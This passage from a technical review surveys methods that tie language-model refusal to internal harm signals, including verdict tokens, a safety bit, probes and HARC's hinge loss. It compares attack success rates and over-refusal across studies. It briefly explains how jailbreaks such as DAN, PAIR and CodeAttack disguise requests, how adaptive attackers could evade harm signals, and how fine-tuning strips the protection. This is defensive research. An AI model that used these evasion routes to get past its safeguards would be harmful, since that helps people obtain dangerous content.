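After fewer than 200 training steps, AlphaAlign was safer than the model trained on example reasoning and refused far fewer harmless prompts. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, plain refusal training reduced the success rate of PAIR attacks to 0.2%, the same as AlphaAlign. AlphaAlign had a clearer advantage in over-refusal, answering 93.1% of harmless prompts compared with 87.3% for refusal training.

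AlphaAlign and SDGO both show that a small model can become much safer without reading a stronger model's safety reasoning. But both reward the model's answers directly, so they can't show whether practice at judging is enough by itself. SInternal isolates judging, but it uses critiques from a stronger model. Two more versions of SInternal would help to show whether its benefit comes from the judging task or from the stronger model. In the first, the small model would write its own critiques. If most of the benefit remained, the stronger model would matter little. In the second, the small model would train on equally long reasoning followed by a safe answer, both written by Claude, for each of the same prompts. If this worked as well as SInternal, the judging task would matter little.

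## Tying refusal to an internal harm signal

Developers can also give a language model a separate output for judging harm, so that it doesn't have to write its judgement down, and make its answers depend on that output. Li and Kim (2025) built such a model in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, and part of its training has nearly the same form as the joint training of image classifiers.

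### A verdict inside the model

Li and Kim put a special classification token at the start of every input. A small classifier takes the network's output for that token and estimates whether the text is benign or malicious. Training has two stages, each with its own loss:

pre-training loss = L_text + 0.01 · L_verdict
fine-tuning loss = L_answer + λ · L_verdict

L_verdict is the cross-entropy of the verdict, and λ was 0.1 or 0.01. In the first stage, the base version of Llama-2-7B went through Wikipedia three times, with labels from a guard model. L_text is the usual loss for predicting every token of a text. If x is the text and y its label, the first stage therefore minimises

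−log p(x) − 0.01 · log p(y|x)

This is the sum used in the joint energy-based model (JEM), but with a much smaller weight on the label, so "generative" here means modelling inputs. The second stage used 29,600 requests, half of them malicious and paired with refusals. L_answer is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for generating answers.

When someone sends a prompt, the system works as follows.

1. The model classifies the prompt.
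2. If the verdict is malicious, the system starts the answer with "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and the model continues from there.
3. If the verdict is benign, the model starts answering and, at selected steps, classifies the last ten tokens it has written.
4. If the verdict turns malicious and stays so for three checks in a row, the system inserts the same words at that point.

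The answer tokens can also draw on the classification token through attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, so the verdict can affect the answer even when the system inserts nothing. The inserted words make use of shallow alignment, since even a base model usually continues to refuse if its answer starts with a refusal.

The table compares attack success rates (ASRs) for three models: Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B, the version Qi and colleagues trained to recover from harmful openings, and the model with a verdict.

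| Attack | Chat version | With recovery examples | With a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer forced | 42.1% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| First 40 tokens forced | 57.0% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Unusual sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The three models had different training data, so the verdict may not explain all of the difference. Li and Kim also added a verdict to Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had little safety training. Its ASR fell from 76.5% to 2.9% on AutoDAN, an automated search for jailbreak prompts, and from 82% to 10% on DeepInception, which uses layered fictions. Scores on mathematics and exam questions barely changed, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

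### The loss or the rule

These results could come from the verdict loss improving the whole network, or from the system acting on the verdict. Li and Kim separated the two by leaving the classification token out of the input, which disables the verdict but keeps all the trained weights.

| Model | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without a verdict | 1.15% | 3.33% |
| Trained with a verdict, token left out | 1.15% | 3.03% |
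| Trained with a verdict, token present | 0.19% | 0.3% |

Without its classification token, the model was no safer than one that had never trained on verdicts. Learning to classify harm had not noticeably changed how it answered, and the improvement came from using the verdict during the answer. But the ordinary model already refused these plain requests almost every time, so a small benefit would be hard to detect. The design also limits transfer from classifying to answering, because the verdict loss has a low weight and the prompt tokens can't attend to the classification token. SInternal's verdict-only training, which had no such limits, made answers safer on disguised requests.

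In other ablations, ASR rose when the classification token attended to the whole prompt and answer instead of a selected part, and when the system inserted no words. Removing the whole pre-training stage raised ASR only slightly. Li and Kim attribute this small effect to errors in the guard model's labels.

The verdict was least certain on DeepInception. The probability of "benign" was close to 0 on most plain harmful requests, but on DeepInception prompts it fluctuated around 0.5 as the answer went on, so the results depended heavily on the settings. The Llama model's attack success rate (ASR) was 6% when a probability below 0.5 counted as malicious, 14% with a threshold of 0.4 and 66% with a threshold of 0.1. Acting on the first malicious verdict instead of waiting for three lowered the ASR from 6% to 2%, but risked interrupting more harmless answers.

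### One bit that switches refusal on

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) made the connection stricter in *Safe Transformer*. They inserted a module halfway through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model. The module reduces the verdict to a single bit, s, which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe.

First they froze the original model and trained the module to classify 36,000 prompts. Then they trained the upper half of the network to respond to the bit. They took 9,000 ordinary instructions, such as a question about the benefits of data visualisation tools, and paired each with both a helpful answer and a refusal:

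loss = −log p(helpful answer | prompt, s = 1) − log p(refusal | prompt, s = 0)

Every prompt appears with both responses, so nothing in its wording predicts a refusal. The model can predict one only from the bit, so it cannot learn to refuse just because a prompt is bluntly worded.

The switch worked almost perfectly on XSTest, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. The model refused every prompt when the bit was fixed at 0. When the bit was fixed at 1, it behaved much like the original model, answering 95.2% of the harmless prompts (the original answered 94.8%) and refusing 39% of the harmful ones (the original refused 42%).

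When the classifier set the bit, the model refused 99.5% of the harmful prompts but answered only about 32% of the harmless ones. It refused, for example, to explain how to kill a Python process. The classifier had separated safe and unsafe prompts almost perfectly on held-out data from its own training collections. But the harmful and harmless examples came from different collections, as they did for the probes that failed on unfamiliar prompts. The classifier could therefore learn cues that had little to do with harm, even though Feng and colleagues had removed the shortcut between its verdict and the refusal.

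The average attack success rate over three benchmarks and four prompt formats fell from 24.1% to 2.2%. The abstract gives a range of 0–0.7%, which leaves out the worst case. When the researchers added a suffix to the requests in AdversarialQA, 19–20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.8% for the same base model fine-tuned only on helpful answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that the suffix shifted the classifier's score. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 36% to 24%.

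### When the verdict is uncertain

*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attached a classifier to the last layer of a frozen model and put prompts in a third, uncertain group when their probabilities of being "harmful" and "safe" were similar. The classifier easily separated ordinary tasks from openly harmful requests. Most jailbreaks fell into the uncertain group, and the classifier often labelled attacks that forced a harmful opening as benign.

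SafeThinker refuses prompts it classifies as harmful. It sends those it classifies as benign to a copy of the model trained, as in Qi and colleagues' work, to recover from harmful openings. For uncertain prompts, it combines the predictions of the original model and the retrained copy token by token, and follows only the copy when the two disagree strongly.

On Llama-3-8B, this brought ASR to 0.2% or less on five jailbreaks, but combining the two models on every prompt, without any classifier, gave the same rates. When the attack forced the opening of the answer, the full system had an ASR of 3.3–5.5%, compared with 5.8–7.9% for that combination. Using the retrained copy for every prompt did best on forced openings (0.6%) but let more jailbreaks through, including 6.6% on DeepInception. Compared with always combining the models, the classifier therefore added a little protection against forced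 openings, and it also lets the system use less compute on easy prompts.

### Checking again during the answer

A disguised request may be hard to classify, but the harm usually becomes more obvious as the model writes its answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to use this without retraining the model. Chat systems mark the end of the user's message by inserting a fixed header before each of the model's turns. Refusal training repeatedly pairs this header with refusals, and the researchers found that inserting it again partway through a harmful answer often makes the model refuse.

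They built two defences on this effect. The first makes a temporary copy of the conversation at intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, inserts the header into it and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the original answer. The second inserts the header and applies a linear probe to the header's activations, without generating any text.

Just after the prompt, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped considerably. Further into the answer, the activations at the inserted header separated clearly, while those at the last token of the answer became more mixed. So it matters where a probe reads the activations, as it did for the directions taken from different prompt tokens.

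The main test forced each model to continue from a long harmful opening. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four test sets. A version trained to recover from harmful openings refused 47–61% of the time, and the probe stopped nearly all the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 harmful tokens. When the first defence inserted the header, the model refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that the probe lowered the average attack success rate on jailbreak prompts from over 50% to below 3%.

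The two versions also give evidence that a model can recognize harm without refusing. A small DeepSeek reasoning model often kept answering after the header appeared, but the probe still detected the harm almost every time. The probe can stop such an answer from outside the model, which would otherwise have continued.

The harmful openings in the main test were all openly harmful and came from one GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply. A jailbreak that makes the model answer in code or cipher might produce a weaker signal. Checking at intervals also lets some harmful text through if the service shows the answer as the model writes it.

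### Harm and refusal at two positions

*HARC* ("harmfulness and refusal coupling") tries to connect harmfulness and refusal in the model's activations, both in the prompt and in the answer. The method needs four directions, each a difference between two averages.

| Direction | Where it is read | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the prompt | last token of the instruction | harmful − harmless prompts |
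| Refusal in the prompt | a template token after the instruction | harmful − harmless prompts |
| Harm in the answer | average of the first 32 answer tokens | harmful − harmless answers |
| Refusal in the answer | average of the first 32 answer tokens | refusals − harmful answers |

The model normally refuses harmful requests, so the researchers removed its refusal direction to get the harmful answers. They then measured how strongly three kinds of successful jailbreak activated the directions in Llama-3.1-8B. DAN has the model play an unrestricted character, PAIR rewords the request, and CodeAttack hides it in a programming task.

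| Input | Harm in prompt | Refusal in prompt | Both, in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | high | high | high |
| DAN | high | low | high |
| PAIR | negative | high | high |
| CodeAttack | near zero | near zero | weaker |

The proposal is meant to fix the DAN case, where the model detects harm but doesn't refuse. With PAIR, the harm signal appears only once the model starts answering, which is a reason to act on the signal while the model is answering, as well as when it reads the prompt.

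PAIR also complicates the theory, because its prompts activated the refusal direction and the model still complied. All the harmful answers activated the answer's refusal direction too, except those to CodeAttack, which activated it weakly or not at all. The paper's explanation is that the signal comes too late to change an answer already under way. It's also possible that the score measures something that usually accompanies refusal but isn't enough to cause it.

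### The hinge loss

HARC measures each signal by a cosine similarity. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harm direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the template token and the refusal direction. The loss on the prompt is

harmful prompt: max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)
harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

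This is called a hinge loss because each term becomes zero past a fixed point. Suppose a harmful prompt has p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. If a harmless prompt had the same values, its loss would be 0.7 and training would lower both signals.

A second hinge loss does the same for the answer. The total also includes a cross-entropy loss on written refusals and a term that keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to the original ones:

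total = prompt hinge + answer hinge + refusal text + 10 · change on harmless prompts

The method applies the hinges to the two to four layers where harm and refusal are most distinct. Training changes the activations, so every 200 steps the method measures the directions again and mixes 30% of the new ones with 70% of the old.

Despite the method's name, no term in this loss connects the two signals. The loss raises p_ref on prompts the researchers labelled harmful, whether or not the model's own harm signal is active. A more literal version of the proposal would penalise max(0, p_harm − p_ref), which needs no label and depends only on the model's recognition of harm. *HARC* acknowledges that the coupling comes about indirectly, over many steps. After training, the harm and refusal directions were much more similar in the chosen layers, so activity along one was more likely to accompany activity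 along the other.

### What the coupling improved

The researchers trained on plain harmful requests with refusals and on ordinary conversations, and tested on 100 harmful requests for each of four jailbreaks. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (refuses) to 5 (fully complies). The paper calls its main measure an attack success rate, but its appendix defines it as the average score rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

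harm score = (average score − 1) / 4

The table gives harm scores for Llama-3.1-8B, with over-refusal in the last column. A harm score of 0.43 means an average rating of 2.72 out of 5, not that 43% of the attacks succeeded. The PAP attack uses persuasion.

| Training | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Mean | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.245 | 0.350 | 0.430 | 10.9% |
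| Plain fine-tuning, same data | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.455 | 0.157 | 23.9% |
| DPO | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.157 | 0.067 | 48.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.117 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.277 | 0.120 | 11.3% |
| HARC | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.092 | 3.5% |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 10.0% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Here it used 3,000 pairs from a different dataset. The circuit breakers method changes the model's activations on harmful content so that they no longer resemble the original ones.

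HARC lowered the mean harm score from 0.430 to 0.092, reduced over-refusal, and left general ability about the same. DPO lowered the harm score further, to 0.067, but refused almost half of the harmless prompts. On Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC similarly lowered the mean harm score from 0.632 to 0.133 and over-refusal from 9.1% to 2.6%, but adding DPO raised the harm score to 0.260.

The comparison with plain fine-tuning is the most relevant to the proposal. On PAIR and PAP, plain fine-tuning did nearly as well as HARC, so refusals learned from plain requests extended to these two kinds of disguise. Almost two thirds of HARC's average advantage over plain fine-tuning comes from CodeAttack, where plain fine-tuning made the original model worse.

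Plain fine-tuning also lacks the term that protects behaviour on harmless prompts. The ablations add the terms one at a time.

| Losses | PAIR | PAP | CodeAttack | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal text | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.455 | 23.9% |
| The same, plus the harmless-prompt term | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.390 | 6.5% |
| Both, plus the prompt hinge | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.270 | 3.9% |
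| Both, plus the answer hinge | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.220 | 7.8% |
| All four | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 3.5% |

Most of the reduction in over-refusal comes from the harmless-prompt term, which does not involve harm directions. That term also weakened the model's defences, and the hinges restored them. Averaged over the three attacks, the harm score fell from 0.233 without the hinges to 0.120 with both hinges. This substantial improvement, at a low rate of over-refusal, is the fairest estimate of what the coupling added.

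Using both hinges was not clearly better than using one. It led to a higher harm score than either hinge alone on CodeAttack, and also on Qwen. The main advantage of using both was lower over-refusal.

The method also worked on larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, the mean harm score fell from 0.618 to 0.064, and on Qwen-2.5-72B from 0.523 to 0.148. Over-refusal rose slightly on XSTest for both models, and on CoCoNot it rose for Qwen from 2.7% to 14.8%.

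### An attack with almost no harm signal

CodeAttack matters most for the claim about new jailbreaks. Llama scored 0.350 on it before HARC training and 0.290 after, while scores on the other three attacks fell to 0.060 or less. After training, DAN and PAIR prompts activated both harm and refusal, as plain harmful requests do, but CodeAttack prompts still looked much like benign ones.

*HARC* explains this by the weakness of the original signal. Its method strengthens a harm signal that the model already has, and with CodeAttack there was little to strengthen. The paper adds that activations at right angles to the directions produce almost no gradient, but this detail is wrong for a loss based on cosines. The gradient of cos(h, v) with respect to the activation h has length

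√(1 − cos²(h, v)) / ‖h‖

which is largest when h and v are at right angles. A CodeAttack prompt labelled harmful would give a strong training signal. The more likely problem is that the training set had no such prompts, and what the model learned from plain requests changed its activations only on inputs it already processed in a similar way.

Coupling can therefore extend refusal to a new disguise only if the harm signal still appears under that disguise, and it has no obvious way to make the signal itself generalise. The paper suggests including attacks like CodeAttack in the data used to find the directions. This could help against known attacks, but the proposal was meant to protect against attacks that developers haven't thought of.

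CodeAttack's harm score fell much further on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than on the 8B model, from 0.688 to 0.242, possibly because a larger model is better at working out what disguised code would do. The 8B model represents some harm while it writes the code, so a check later in the answer might catch more. DPO lowered CodeAttack's harm score to 0.157 without using a harm direction, but its high rate of over-refusal makes that figure hard to compare.

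### Attackers who know the defence

The evaluation of HARC was fixed, meaning it used attacks that existed before the defence. Even the PAIR prompts came from an earlier published set. An adaptive evaluation would let the attacker respond to the defence, but according to the paper, HARC was not tested against attackers who know how the coupling works.

Defences that do well against fixed sets of attacks have often failed once researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

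Persistence alone can make a large difference. Suppose a defence stops 99% of prompts from a fixed set, and an attacker can try 100 rewordings of one request. If each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent. A provider may block an account after many refusals, but attackers can learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

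An attacker with a copy of the model can search more directly for wordings that keep both p_harm and p_ref low. CodeAttack already keeps both low on Llama, even though it wasn't designed to attack HARC. Attacks on the signal itself are a concern because, in the image results, slightly altered photographs pushed the original JEM's detection of unfamiliar images far below chance.

Someone with the weights can also remove the connection by further training. HARC's protection on Llama-3.1-8B disappeared after about 160 harmful examples, roughly as quickly as the protection from plain fine-tuning. Circuit breakers gave partial protection until about 400. The paper argues that HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the activations, which is also why it preserves general ability. This is a bigger problem for models that anyone can download than for a chatbot behind a web service,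 where users can't change the weights.

### A direct test of joint training

None of these methods isolates how modelling inputs affects refusal. HARC and Safe Transformer add no loss on the prompt's tokens, and Any-Depth Alignment doesn't train the language model at all. Li and Kim come closest, because the loss in their pre-training stage covers both the text and the label. But removing that stage removes three passes of training on the labels as well as the training on the text. The texts were also encyclopedia articles, not requests to a chatbot, so the stage's small benefit is weak evidence about the effect of modelling prompts.

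A cleaner experiment would train copies of one base model on the same labelled prompts and answers, for the same number of updates.

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Answers | −log p(answer \| prompt) |
| Answers and verdicts | the same, − log p(label \| prompt) |
| Answers and prompts | the same as the first, − log p(prompt) |
| All three | −log p(answer \| prompt) − log p(label \| prompt) − log p(prompt) |

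Comparing the fourth version with the second would show what modelling prompts adds to a model that already learns to judge harm. A fifth version could model p(prompt | label) instead of p(prompt), since this change helped the toxic-comment classifier when modelling the text alone did not.

The test would need jailbreak types absent from training, and attackers who can revise their prompts against each version. It would also have to compare the versions at the same over-refusal rate.
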